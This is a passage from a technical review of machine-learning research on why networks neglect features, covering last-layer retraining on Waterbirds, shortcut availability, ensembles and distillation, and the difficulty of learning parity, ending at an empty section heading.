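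Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. Its average accuracy was 98.1%, weighted by each group's share of the training images, but its worst-group accuracy was 74.9%. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023), ordinary training fits all four training groups perfectly but still does badly on new images of waterbirds on land. The network has probably memorised many of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land instead of learning from them to rely on the bird.

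They then froze the network, discarded its last layer and trained a new one on held-out validation images. They used 133 images from each group, 532 in all, so that the background no longer predicted the label. The network produces 2,048 activations per image, far more than the number of images, so they added a penalty that sets many of the new weights to zero. They did this for ten random draws from the validation set and averaged the ten sets of weights.

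Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell to 94.2%, as expected when a network relies less on a cue that is usually right. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained all the layers from scratch on balanced validation images, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%. A few hundred images are evidently too few to teach a network to recognise birds, but enough to change how heavily it weights the features it already encodes. In the hair-colour task, where blond men are the rare group, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%.

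The original last layer already used the bird to some extent. The same study trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested them, without retraining, on ordinary test images and on images of birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
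| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background recognised 94% of the birds when the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logit for a whole image was close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. The network therefore seems to process the bird and the background almost separately and add the results at the end, and it makes a mistake when the background contributes more than the bird.

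The network trained only on grey backgrounds could not have learned from Waterbirds to use scenery as a cue. Yet its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was about the same as that of the network trained on 95% matching backgrounds. Scenery can apparently cause errors just by making the bird harder to recognise, unless the network had already learned to associate birds with scenery from ImageNet.

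Strictly speaking, the bird in Waterbirds is a used feature with too little weight. A variant of MNIST-CIFAR is a better example of complete disuse. Its images have a zero or one in the top half and, instead of the photograph, a seven or nine in the bottom half. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network on these images from random weights. When the top digit always predicted the label, the network again did not use the harder half, and its worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still identify the bottom digit with 99% accuracy, so the network had encoded that digit even though it did not affect the answer.

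### Features that training weakens

These results seem to conflict with those of Hermann and Lampinen, who found that training can weaken a feature even when it predicts the label perfectly. They made 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes with one of ten textures in one of ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify one of these features while the other two varied independently. They used linear probes before and after training to measure how well each feature could be read from the upper layers.

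Much of the information could be decoded before training. In an AlexNet with random weights, a probe at the last convolutional layer decoded colour perfectly, shape less well and texture least well. On the images of large letters made of small letters, probes of the same untrained layer identified both kinds of letter with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Training the network to classify colour, shape or texture made that feature easier to decode and the other two harder, though probes still decoded them at better than chance.

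Hermann and Lampinen then made two features predict the label perfectly. With colour and shape, colour remained almost perfectly readable, while shape became harder to read in two of AlexNet's upper layers than it had been before training. With shape and texture, shape was easier to read, and texture fell below its untrained level in one layer. In each case, training favoured the feature that had been easier to read at the start. Networks trained on ImageNet show the reverse preference, for texture over shape. Random cropping favours texture, so its absence here may have contributed to the difference.

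When one feature always matched the label and another matched it only some of the time, training also usually weakened the second feature, by about the same amount at most levels of agreement. The second feature became slightly easier to read than in the untrained AlexNet only at 90% agreement, the highest level tested.

In a third experiment, training a new last layer could not have recovered the unused feature. Each example was a list of 32 bits. The first 16 carried an easy, linear feature, and the other 16 carried an exclusive-or that matched the label 90% of the time. The network still relied on the easy feature when it matched the label only 80% of the time. Probes could read the exclusive-or reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Yet probes could still read single input bits with about 80% accuracy, even when the feature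 they belonged to was unpredictive, so the network had kept the parts of the difficult feature without combining them.

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that a network still encodes the harder feature if the easy one sometimes fails, or if the two are similar enough in difficulty. The exclusive-or is an exception to the first condition, because the network did not encode it even though the easy feature was wrong for a fifth of the examples. This shows that a network can fail to encode a predictive feature, but the network was small and trained on 256 lists of bits, so we can't infer how often this happens with photographs.

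### Availability against predictive power

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* describes experiments that vary availability and predictive power separately. Each example has two hidden values, a core feature z₁ and a shortcut z₂, which the experimenters write into a list of 100 numbers:

x = a₁z₁w₁ + a₂z₂w₂.

The vectors w₁ and w₂ are random unit vectors, and a₁ and a₂ set how strongly each feature appears in the input. The sign of the core feature matches the label 90% of the time. The shortcut feature is no more reliable, but a₂ is larger than a₁. Making a feature larger adds no information, so an ideal classifier would ignore size.

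The trained networks did take account of it, and a large enough shortcut outweighed the more predictive core feature. The bias grew with depth and was smaller in networks with linear hidden layers.

A theoretical analysis of very wide networks with two layers gives the same result. A linear network shows no preference for the more available feature, while a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product

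a × μ,

where μ is the distance of a class average from zero, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 80% of the time has a μ of 0.84. The less reliable feature should therefore have the greater influence once it is more than 1.28/0.84, or about 1.5, times as large. The analysis uses several approximations, including a very narrow spread within each class, and it gives the direction of the preference but not its strength. It separates two quantities that the theory of gradient starvation combines into a single "strength".

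In images, covering a larger area can make a feature more available. The experimenters trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. The network relied too much on the larger object, even when it was less predictive.

A similar effect appears in Waterbirds. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on images with mismatched birds and backgrounds fell much more than an ideal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on these images. So part of the preference for the background comes from its size and colour rather than from how well it predicts the label.

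The bird can also interfere with recognising the background. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task and trained networks to label the background, with the bird as the misleading cue. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on whole images and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds.

Availability and predictive power are also hard to separate in a trained network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rises with its correlation with the label. The measure can also miss a shortcut when there are several. In Waterbirds, landbirds are the large majority, and this imbalance became a shortcut of its own, perhaps because a network can do well by predicting "landbird" in uncertain cases.

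### When a new last layer is not enough

The success on Waterbirds depends heavily on ImageNet pretraining. When Kirichenko and colleagues kept the ImageNet-trained network fixed and trained only a new last layer on balanced bird images, worst-group accuracy was 88.7%, so most of what the new layer needed was in the network before any training on Waterbirds. When they trained the network on Waterbirds from random weights instead, worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, and a new last layer raised it only to 53.9%, little better than guessing. On the hair-colour dataset, which has over 160,000 training images, a new last layer raised the worst-group accuracy of a network trained from random weights from 39.8% to 85.0%. So networks can learn an underused feature from a biased dataset if the dataset is large enough, but Waterbirds is not good evidence of this.

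A new last layer is also a kind of probe, and it may pick up information that the network never learned to extract. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the top digit alone, then trained a new last layer to classify the bottom half of complete images. It distinguished sevens from nines with 92.5% accuracy, coats from dresses with 92.1% and cars from trucks with 61.4%. Nothing in the network's original training required it to distinguish these classes, so its filters must have been general enough to preserve information about them.

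These figures are the baseline that a new last layer has to beat to show that a network encodes a feature. When the top digit always predicted the label, the new layer clearly beat the baseline only for the sevens and nines, at 99%. For clothes and vehicles it did no better than the baseline, so there is little sign that those networks had learned the harder feature. When the top digit was wrong for just 1% of training images, all three harder features beat the baseline and were almost as readable as in a network trained on them alone. Evidently, a few exceptions in the training data can determine whether a network encodes a feature.

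*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) describes an intermediate case. Du paired digits with photographs of cars, trucks, cats and dogs, and labelled each image by its photograph. In training, one digit appeared only with cars and cats, and another only with trucks and dogs, so a network that used the digit needed only to distinguish vehicles from animals. On test images that mixed all the pairings, the network mostly still classified this way. It labelled 99% of dogs "cat" when they appeared with the digit previously paired with cars and cats.

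Accuracy on these test images was 49.2%. A new last layer raised it to 68.1%, compared with 87.8% for a network trained on the photographs alone. The network had learned to tell vehicles from animals, which it did correctly for 96.8% of images, but had learned only part of the difference between cars and trucks or cats and dogs. Du suggests that the intermediate layers may have lost some of the information.

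Texture bias falls between these cases too. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the lower layers of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and trained a new last layer on Stylized-ImageNet. Shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained entirely on Stylized-ImageNet. The last layer accounts for some of the neglect of shape, but most of the increase requires different lower layers. They also tested a network that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on both ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet, then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Its shape bias was 20.5%, so it relied on shape no more than a standard network.

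*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) examines why retraining helps by varying the ratio of rare to common groups in both the original training set and the images used to train the new last layer. Retraining gave significant gains only when the retraining set was better balanced than the original training set. A new last layer trained at a given ratio reached about the same worst-group accuracy as a whole network trained at that ratio.

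The training set's composition helps to explain this result. Among the Waterbirds training images with a land background, 3,498 show landbirds and 56 show waterbirds, so the background alone gives odds of 62 to 1 in favour of a landbird. A classifier that weighed the evidence correctly would label one of these images "waterbird" only if the bird's appearance favoured that answer by more than 62 to 1. Retraining on more images with the same odds would restore the same weights, whereas in a balanced set the odds are even. The last layer's preference for the background is therefore not just a failure of optimisation, though the comparison with an ideal classifier suggests that networks rely on the background more than they should.

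Balancing the four groups does not solve every problem. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found on medical data that retraining can help the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to misleading cues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that a retrained network's accuracy on coloured digits drops substantially when the mix of images within a group changes.

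### Diagnosing one misread bird

Suppose a network classifies a gull in a forest as a landbird. We should check the dataset's label before looking for a cause, because Waterbirds wrongly lists three species of landbird as waterbirds. Here the network is wrong, because a gull is a waterbird.

The next step is to put the same gull in several forests and on several lakes. If the network usually labels it "landbird" in forests and "waterbird" on lakes, the network is using the background as a cue. If the label varies from one forest to another, the background may only be interfering with how the network recognises the bird.

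Suppose a network classifies birds by adding a logit from the bird to a logit from the background, with positive values meaning "waterbird". If a gull contributes +1.5 and a forest behind it contributes −2.5, the total is −1, and the network gives "waterbird" a probability of 27%. Replacing the forest with a lake that contributes +2.5 would raise the probability to 98%. Saying that the network used the background correctly describes the error but does not explain why the gull contributed so little. The network may not encode the difference between waterbirds and landbirds, may encode it weakly, or may encode it well but give it too little weight.

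Weak encoding and low weight are different problems. For example, the best linear reading of bird type from a network's activations might average +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. If the readings for each class have a standard deviation of 0.5, their sign is right for 98% of birds, and the network can use the feature once the last layer gives it more weight. If the standard deviation is 2, the sign is right for only 69%, and a larger weight increases the errors along with the signal. If the feature is absent from the activations, the readings average zero for both classes.

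To tell these cases apart, one can train a new last layer on balanced images and compare its accuracy with two reference points. The upper one is the accuracy of a network trained on birds without backgrounds. The lower one is the accuracy of a new last layer on a network trained only on backgrounds, a task that doesn't require learning about birds. If the original network started from ImageNet weights, both reference networks should too.

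| | Low weight | Weak encoding | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with new last layer | Near the upper reference | Between the two | No better than the lower reference |
| Measured example | Waterbirds after ImageNet: 92.9% | Du's photographs with digits: 68.1%, upper reference 87.8% | Cars and trucks with a perfectly predictive digit: about the lower reference of 61.4% |
| Repair | New last layer trained on balanced images | Retrain lower layers on balanced or more varied images | Train on data that require the feature, or start from a network that has it |

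The test describes the network's behaviour on many images, and this gull may be an exception. To check, one can pass the gull's activations through several new last layers, each trained on a different balanced sample. If nearly all of them classify it as a waterbird, the original last layer gave the gull's features too little weight. If their classifications differ, the network encodes this gull weakly, even if it encodes most waterbirds well.

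For the pretrained network on Waterbirds, low weight in the last layer appears to be the main cause of errors in the worst group. Before the last layer was retrained, the error rate in that group was 25.1%. Afterwards it was at most 7.1% in every group, so retraining removed about 70% of the errors in the group that had been worst. Some of the remaining errors may be due to wrong labels, and others to birds that the network does not encode well.

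Correcting a feature's low weight takes only a few hundred images, but balancing those images requires knowing which cue is misleading. Hill and colleagues describe a method that avoids this requirement by giving more weight to images for which the original network assigned the correct label a low probability. In Waterbirds, many of these images show birds on the wrong background, so the weighting partly balances the groups without background labels.

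If the last layer does not encode the bird well enough, probes of the earlier layers can show where the information is lost, and retraining can start from there. Pretraining can supply a feature when the training set is too small for the network to learn it. For example, fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained network on balanced validation images alone gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 35.6% when training started from random weights. If a network still fails to learn the feature when nothing else predicts the label, the cause is more likely to be limited capacity or optimisation difficulty, and additional balanced data of the same kind may not help.

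Repeating the original intervention can show whether the chosen repair worked. If it did, the gull should keep its label in both the forest and the lake scenes, and replacing it with a sparrow should change the label in both.

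## Networks trained alike that learn different features

In the experiments so far, one feature had an advantage over another because it was easier to learn, larger or more predictive. Ensembles provide evidence that networks also leave features unused when no feature has such an advantage. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, trained ten copies of ResNet-34, differing only in their random seeds, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Their test accuracy averaged 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Averaging the ten networks' outputs for each picture gave an accuracy of 76.9%.

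Every copy fitted almost all the training images, and all performed about equally well, so the ensemble must have gained because the copies made different mistakes, not because it corrected a few failed runs. Allen-Zhu and Li propose that each random initialisation leads a network to learn a different subset of the features that would identify a class.

### Several sufficient features per class

The "multi-view" theory assumes that each class has several features, any one of which is enough to recognise it. A car, for example, can be recognised by its wheels, headlights or windows. Most photographs of cars show all of these, but one taken from the front may hide the wheels.

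In a hypothetical dataset, there are many classes, each with two features and 1,000 training pictures. Of the car pictures, 700 show both wheels and headlights, 150 show only wheels and 150 show only headlights. Every picture also contains traces of other classes' features at a tenth of full strength. For example, a headlight may look slightly like a cat's eye.

At the start of training, the network's random weights respond slightly more to one feature than to the other. The theory uses a smoothed version of ReLU that rises with the fourth power of small inputs, so a response z grows at a rate proportional to z³. This makes 1/z² fall at the same steady rate for both features. If the response to wheels starts at 1.1 and the response to headlights at 1.0, the 10% lead grows to about fourfold by the time the wheel response reaches 10, because the headlight response has reached only 2.3.

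The network now classifies 850 of the 1,000 cars correctly. As its margin on them grows, they almost stop contributing to the gradient. The other 150 cars have no visible wheels, and they are too few for the network to learn about headlights before it memorises each picture by its random noise. It reaches 100% accuracy on the training pictures. In new pictures of cars without visible wheels, it finds no evidence for "car", so faint traces of other classes decide the answer. Its test accuracy is 85%.

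A network initialised differently may learn headlights first. It also reaches 85%, but it fails on cars whose headlights are hidden. Suppose a feature at full strength adds 1 to the score for its class. For a car without visible wheels, the ensemble's average score for "car" is then the share of its members that learned headlights, while a trace adds at most 0.1 to the score for "cat". If each of ten members learned either wheels or headlights at random, the ensemble can misclassify the car only if fewer than two learned headlights, and the probability of that is about 1%.

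Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for two-layer convolutional networks with many classes. If a share μ of the pictures shows only one feature at full strength, a single network's test error is close to μ/2, and an ensemble's is at most μ/1,000. Two units per class are enough to represent every feature, and the networks in the theorem have more, so they do not lack capacity.

The account resembles gradient starvation, except that chance determines which feature keeps the other from being learned. This difference explains why ensembles failed on MNIST-CIFAR, where networks learned the digit from every random start.

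### Training together and training apart

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, so its advantage might come from its size. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li added up the outputs of several networks and trained the sum from the start as one large network. This network could represent everything the ensemble could.

They also distilled each ensemble into a new network of the original size by training it to match the ensemble's probabilities. In self-distillation, the new network learns to match a single network instead. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100. The last number in a name such as ResNet-28-10 is how many times wider the network is than the standard version.

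| Architecture | One network | Ensemble of ten | Trained as one | Distilled from ensemble | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7% | 76.9% | 68.9% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 73.2% | 79.0% | 78.1% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 81.8% | 83.8% | 83.6% |

Training the summed networks jointly removed the gain, and in the narrower architectures it did worse than training a single network. (For ResNet-28-10, memory limits allowed only four networks in the sum.) The theory suggests that this is because the networks share an output and therefore an error, so once one of them has learned to detect wheels, the gradient for learning to detect headlights shrinks in all of them.

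Joint training seems to be at a disadvantage only when networks have to learn their features. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the comparison with simplified models that keep their randomly initialised features and learn only how to weight them. With one such model on CIFAR-10, joint training reached 74.7% accuracy, against 73.3% for the ensemble, and distillation gave no gain.

According to the theory, distillation works because the ensemble's probabilities contain information that the labels leave out. For a car whose headlights resemble a cat's eyes, the ensemble gives "cat" a slightly higher probability, because some of its members recognise cats by their eyes. A student that recognises cats only by their ears must also learn about eyes to match this probability. The student can therefore learn a new feature even from pictures it already classifies correctly. In self-distillation, the student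 keeps its own features and gains those of one other network. In the illustration, the two networks together would have learned three quarters of the features on average, and the error would fall from 15% to 7.5%.

Students of the original size improved without any new labels or pictures, so the original networks had the capacity to learn more than they did. But the standard-width student recovered only 40% of the ensemble's gain, while students twice as wide recovered 50% and 56%, and those ten times as wide recovered between 72% and 84%. Capacity may therefore limit how many of an ensemble's features one network can hold, even if it does not explain why ordinary training stops adding features so early.

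If the students had learned most of the ensemble's features, combining them should have helped less than combining the original networks. Ten students of the ResNet-28-2 ensemble averaged 78.9%, and an ensemble of them reached 80.4%, a gain of 1.4 points compared with 4.8 for the original networks.

### Do photographs have this structure?

Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for redundant features in real pictures. They fed the activations from a middle layer of a trained network to new networks, keeping only an eighth of the channels (a channel is the output of one filter). The accuracy of a single ResNet-28-2 fell from 76.1% to 70.8%, but that of an ensemble fell only from 80.3% to 78.8%. If different members received different channels, however, the ensemble received more of the input than any one member. When Allen-Zhu and Li instead averaged the channels in groups of eight, a single network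 reached 71.6% and the ensemble only 76.3%.

Heat maps showing which parts of a picture influenced each network give more direct evidence. They show that ten ResNet-34s relied on different parts of the same cars, so at least some of the features that one network learned and another missed seem to be visible. A network that uses only one of two visible features has less evidence to outweigh a faint pattern that an attacker changes. However, an ensemble's accuracy doesn't show how much of its improvement over a single network comes from visible features.

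Other measurements conflict with the theory. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, trained 20 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, each on a different random selection of 45,000 pictures. They defined a network's features as the 50 directions along which its last-layer activations varied most, and treated strongly correlated directions in different networks as the same feature. Of the 680 resulting features, a few were very common in the pictures and most were rare. More networks learned the common ones.

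The multi-view theory predicts that pictures with more features are easier to classify, but Jiang and colleagues found the opposite. Pictures with few features tended to be typical members of their class, while those with many showed unusual objects or viewpoints. Jiang and colleagues propose that typical pictures contain a few common features and unusual ones contain many rare features. Part of the conflict may come from defining a feature as a direction in the activations, which need not be evidence for the correct class. An unusual picture could activate many directions because it resembles several classes. Under either explanation, the two-feature car is too simple a model of CIFAR-10, though different networks could still learn different rare features.

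### Several small networks against one large one

A feature that adds little on the task a network was trained for may be useful on another. Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, used other tasks to look for features that single networks miss. They trained ResNet-50s separately on ImageNet with different random seeds and concatenated their last-layer activations. They then trained a new linear classifier on the combined activations for a different dataset, such as iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

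They compared the joined networks with wider single networks and with the same joined architecture trained as one network. The last three columns show accuracy with a new linear classifier.

| Network | Weights | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% | 90.6% |
| One, twice as wide | 94 million | 77.6% | 37.3% | 72.7% | 90.9% |
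| One, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% | 92.1% |
| Four, trained as one | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% | 90.6% |
| Four, trained separately | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% | 93.1% |
| Ten, trained separately | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% | 93.8% |

The widest network and the ten separate networks were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but the ten were 11 points better on iNaturalist, even though they had fewer weights in total. Making one network larger hardly helped it learn the features that iNaturalist needed.

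Comparing four networks trained separately with four trained jointly is the clearest test of capacity, because the architectures are identical. Separate training gave higher accuracy on all four datasets. Zhang and Bottou also measured how well each part of the jointly trained network could classify ImageNet by itself. One part reached 74.3%, but the others had learned almost nothing about the task and reached 9.3%, 1.0% and 0.4%. The jointly trained network was still 4 points better than a single ResNet-50 on iNaturalist, so some of the advantage of joined networks may come from giving the new classifier more activations to use.

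The training objective does little to preserve redundant features. Zhang and Bottou count a feature as adding information only if it lets a linear classifier reach a lower loss. If training could minimise the expected loss with no limit on the number of features, joining two trained networks would add no information about the original task, though it could add information about another task.

Standard training also penalises large weights, which tends to make networks discard redundant features. Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without this penalty. The penalty raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9%, but when they trained a new linear classifier on the network's features for CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy from 49.7% to 29.2%. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and the classifier on CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered accuracy by only 3 points.

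A network may also learn features during training and then lose them. In a test with very few examples of each new class, Zhang and Bottou joined five snapshots of one network, taken at different points in a single training run with large steps. The combination did about as well as five separately trained networks and much better than the best single snapshot. They conclude that the network found diverse features during training but did not accumulate them. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. When they joined four ImageNet networks and fine-tuned them together on iNaturalist, accuracy was 64.5%, barely higher than the 64.2% for one network. Fine-tuning the four separately and then joining them gave 68.4%.

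Joint training did not always lose features. With SimSiam, a label-free objective similar to SimCLR, four ResNet-18s trained jointly on CIFAR-10 reached 64.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100, slightly more than four trained separately (63.1%). But with two networks, separate training was almost 4 points better. Feature starvation between networks may depend on the objective.

### Disagreement and variance

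An ensemble can also improve just because averaging reduces the variance of its members' predictions. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, make this precise for the Brier score, a measure of error. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. For any picture,

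ensemble's Brier score = members' average Brier score − variance of their predictions.

Suppose two networks classify an image of a cat. One gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3, and each gives the rest to "dog". Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.98, which average 0.50. The average of their predictions is 0.6 for "cat", which scores 0.32. This is 0.18 lower than the average score, and the 0.18 is the variance of the predictions, summed over both classes. This equality holds whether the networks disagree because they learned different features or because of random noise in their weights, so the lower error of the averaged prediction is not, by itself, evidence of additional features.

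Allen-Zhu and Li argue against the variance explanation because their networks' accuracies differed by only a few tenths of a point. On artificial data with a bell-curve distribution, accuracies varied more and ensembles gave no benefit. But networks can be equally accurate and still disagree on many pictures. In the car illustration, every network scores 85%, yet one that learned wheels and one that learned headlights disagree on 30% of cars. A stronger argument of theirs is that averaging the predictions of networks that guess at random lowers the loss without improving accuracy, so lower variance does not guarantee higher accuracy.

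The two explanations are compatible, since the multi-view theory offers a reason for the variance. It is less clear whether an ensemble learns anything that a larger network would not. Abe and colleagues compared four averaged ResNet-18s with a single wider network on CIFAR-10. The two had nearly the same Brier score and tended to improve on the same pictures. Allen-Zhu and Li's results on CIFAR-100 are consistent with this, as one double-width ResNet-34 reached 77.0%, about the same as the ensemble of ten narrower ones. More capacity can evidently replace an ensemble on the original task, although ensembling the double-width networks still added 4.5 points.

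Abe and colleagues also tested ensembles on blurred, foggy and newly collected pictures of the same classes. The ensembles did about as well as one would expect from a single network with the same accuracy on ordinary pictures. Zhang and Bottou found large differences between networks with equal accuracy on ImageNet, but they trained a new classifier for new classes, whereas Abe and colleagues kept the original classes and classifiers. A feature that helps to distinguish two species of plant may not help to recognise a dog in fog, so the experiments with new classes are better evidence of missing features. A classifier trained on joined networks can also average out noise, but noise alone would not easily explain an 11-point difference on iNaturalist between networks that did equally well on ImageNet.

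### Making networks differ on purpose

If random starts lead to different features by chance, a method that forces networks to differ should find more features. Yunis tested this by training ResNet-18s on small ImageNet pictures and measuring the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on their features for CIFAR-100. A single network four times as wide reached 25.1%, and ten ordinary networks with different random starts reached 29.8% together. Removing the leading weight directions, as he had done on MNIST-CIFAR, gave 30.4%, only 0.6 points more than the ten ordinary networks.

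Penalising similarity between the networks worked better. For each pair of pictures in a batch, one can measure how similar a network's middle-layer activations are. Linear CKA compares these similarities between two networks. Yunis trained the networks one after another and, at each step, penalised the current one for high CKA with a randomly chosen earlier one. The resulting ensemble reached 35.7% with the best of several penalty settings. Training from ten ordinary random starts had evidently missed useful features.

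The same approach failed in language modelling. Yunis trained small transformers on a collection of stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. None of his methods for increasing diversity clearly improved on an ordinary ensemble of six networks, whose cross-entropy was 7.68 (lower is better). This ensemble predicted the new text better than one network three times as wide, although the wide network was slightly better on the stories.

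| Method | Cross-entropy on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Different random starts only | 7.68 |
| Penalty on similar activations, five versions | 7.69 to 7.72 |
| Reward for different predictions, three versions | 7.66 to 7.69 |
| More weight on tokens an earlier network predicted badly | 7.65 to 7.66 |
| More weight on tokens an earlier network was unsure about | 7.65 |

The standard deviations were mostly 0.01 to 0.03, so the small improvements at the bottom of the table could be due to chance. Weighting the networks' predictions by their confidence, or by how much they differed from the rest of the ensemble, did not help.

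Yunis suggests that the language models satisfied the similarity penalty without changing what they did. Their activations became less similar, but the gradients of their ordinary loss stayed as similar as in an unpenalised ensemble, whereas the penalty changed both in the image networks. An image classifier has relatively few classes to distinguish, which may leave it room to represent them in another way. A language model cannot predict every token correctly and needs much more of its capacity for the task. On this account, capacity limits the search for new features in language but did not in the image experiments.

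The other methods may have failed for different reasons. Rewarding disagreement pushes a network away from an earlier prediction even when that prediction was correct. Giving more weight to difficult tokens may waste effort on those that no network could predict. Yunis also suggests that the difficult tokens may already dominate ordinary training, in which case the extra weight would lead to much the same solution.

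Some improvements may not have shown up in the test. A cross-entropy of 7.68 means the network typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 2,200. A network that predicts this poorly could learn several new features of the stories without predicting Wikipedia noticeably better.

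## Rules that people see at once and gradient descent struggles to find

In most of the experiments so far, a network ignored a feature because another feature already predicted the label. A strict test of optimisation difficulty needs data that only one rule fits, a network that can represent that rule, and plenty of varied examples.

### Parity

The best-understood case is parity. The input is a string of n bits, and the label depends only on whether a fixed subset of those bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When the subset has two bits, parity is the exclusive-or that Hermann and Lampinen used.

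In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks to compute the parity of a randomly chosen subset of the bits in an n-bit string. A single hidden layer of about 1.5n ReLU units can represent any of these rules, and the networks had 10n. The task became harder as the strings got longer, and with about 30 bits, accuracy was still at chance after a reasonable amount of training.

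The reason is that the gradient says almost nothing about which bits matter. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the loss is simply −y × output. The gradient for one weight is then −E[y × g(x)], where g(x) is how fast the output for input x changes with that weight. The rule affects the gradient only through the correlation between y and g. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated and behave like perpendicular axes. The squared correlations of g with all 2ⁿ parities add up to the average of g², just as a vector's squared components add up to its squared length. Averaged over all possible rules,

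(E[y × g(x)])² = E[g(x)²] / 2ⁿ.

With 30 bits, 2ⁿ is about a billion, so the gradient is typically about 1/33,000 the size of g. An average over B examples has a random error of about 1/√B the size of g, so detecting the signal would take roughly a billion examples per step. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a similar bound for the usual losses and for any architecture, so a wider or deeper network does not help.

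If all the labels in a parity problem are correct, solving a set of linear equations recovers the subset quickly. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent can also learn parities efficiently if it uses small batches and specially constructed starting weights that do not depend on the subset.

Rules with few relevant bits are easier to learn because there are fewer candidates. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on the parity of k bits out of n. For k = 3 and n = 50 there are 19,600 subsets. Each example rules out about half of the wrong subsets, so 20 examples are almost always enough in principle to identify the right one, but gradient descent needs far more. The number of training steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, which is close to the theoretical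 minimum for methods that learn only from noisy averages over the data. When n was at most 30 and k at most four, the networks succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs, given a suitable learning rate. Even networks with only k hidden units, just enough to represent the rule, succeeded when the batches were large enough.

A simplified case shows why each additional relevant bit makes parity so much harder to learn. One ReLU unit has 51 inputs of +1 or −1 and all its weights equal 1, so it is active when most inputs are +1. For a relevant bit, the gradient is proportional to the correlation between the majority value of the inputs and the parity of the other k − 1 relevant bits. For an irrelevant bit, the parity covers k + 1 bits, which are the k relevant bits and the irrelevant bit itself. The majority correlates better with the parity of smaller groups, so relevant bits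 have larger gradients. With two relevant bits, the correlations are about 0.11 for relevant bits and 0.0023 for the rest. With four, they are about 0.0023 and 0.00015. Going from two relevant bits to four therefore raises the number of examples needed to detect the relevant bits' correlation from roughly 80 to about 190,000.

In most of the networks, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues found that the networks were making progress during the flat stretch, rather than searching at random until they got lucky. None of a million runs succeeded near the start, and the time to success depended mainly on the starting weights, not on which examples came up. The largest change in any weight also grew steadily while accuracy was flat. An experimenter who stopped during this stretch would wrongly conclude that the network cannot learn the rule. But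 waiting is practical only when few bits matter, and the random subsets in the earlier experiment contained about 15 of the 30 bits. On a task where three of 40 bits mattered, widening the networks shortened learning times only up to a point.

Parity is not a visible feature. People looking at a row of 30 black and white squares can't tell whether an odd number of a particular 15 are black unless they know which 15 to count and then count them.

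Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also built a visual version of the problem. Each example consisted of k small pictures of a line sloping up or down, and the label was the parity of the slopes. With two pictures, the parity depends on whether the lines slope the same way, which people see at once. Training on this label alone became much slower as k grew, until the network made no progress in 20,000 steps. When they also supplied the slope of each line, the same architecture learned far faster, and they trained it for only 2,500 steps.

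### Same or different

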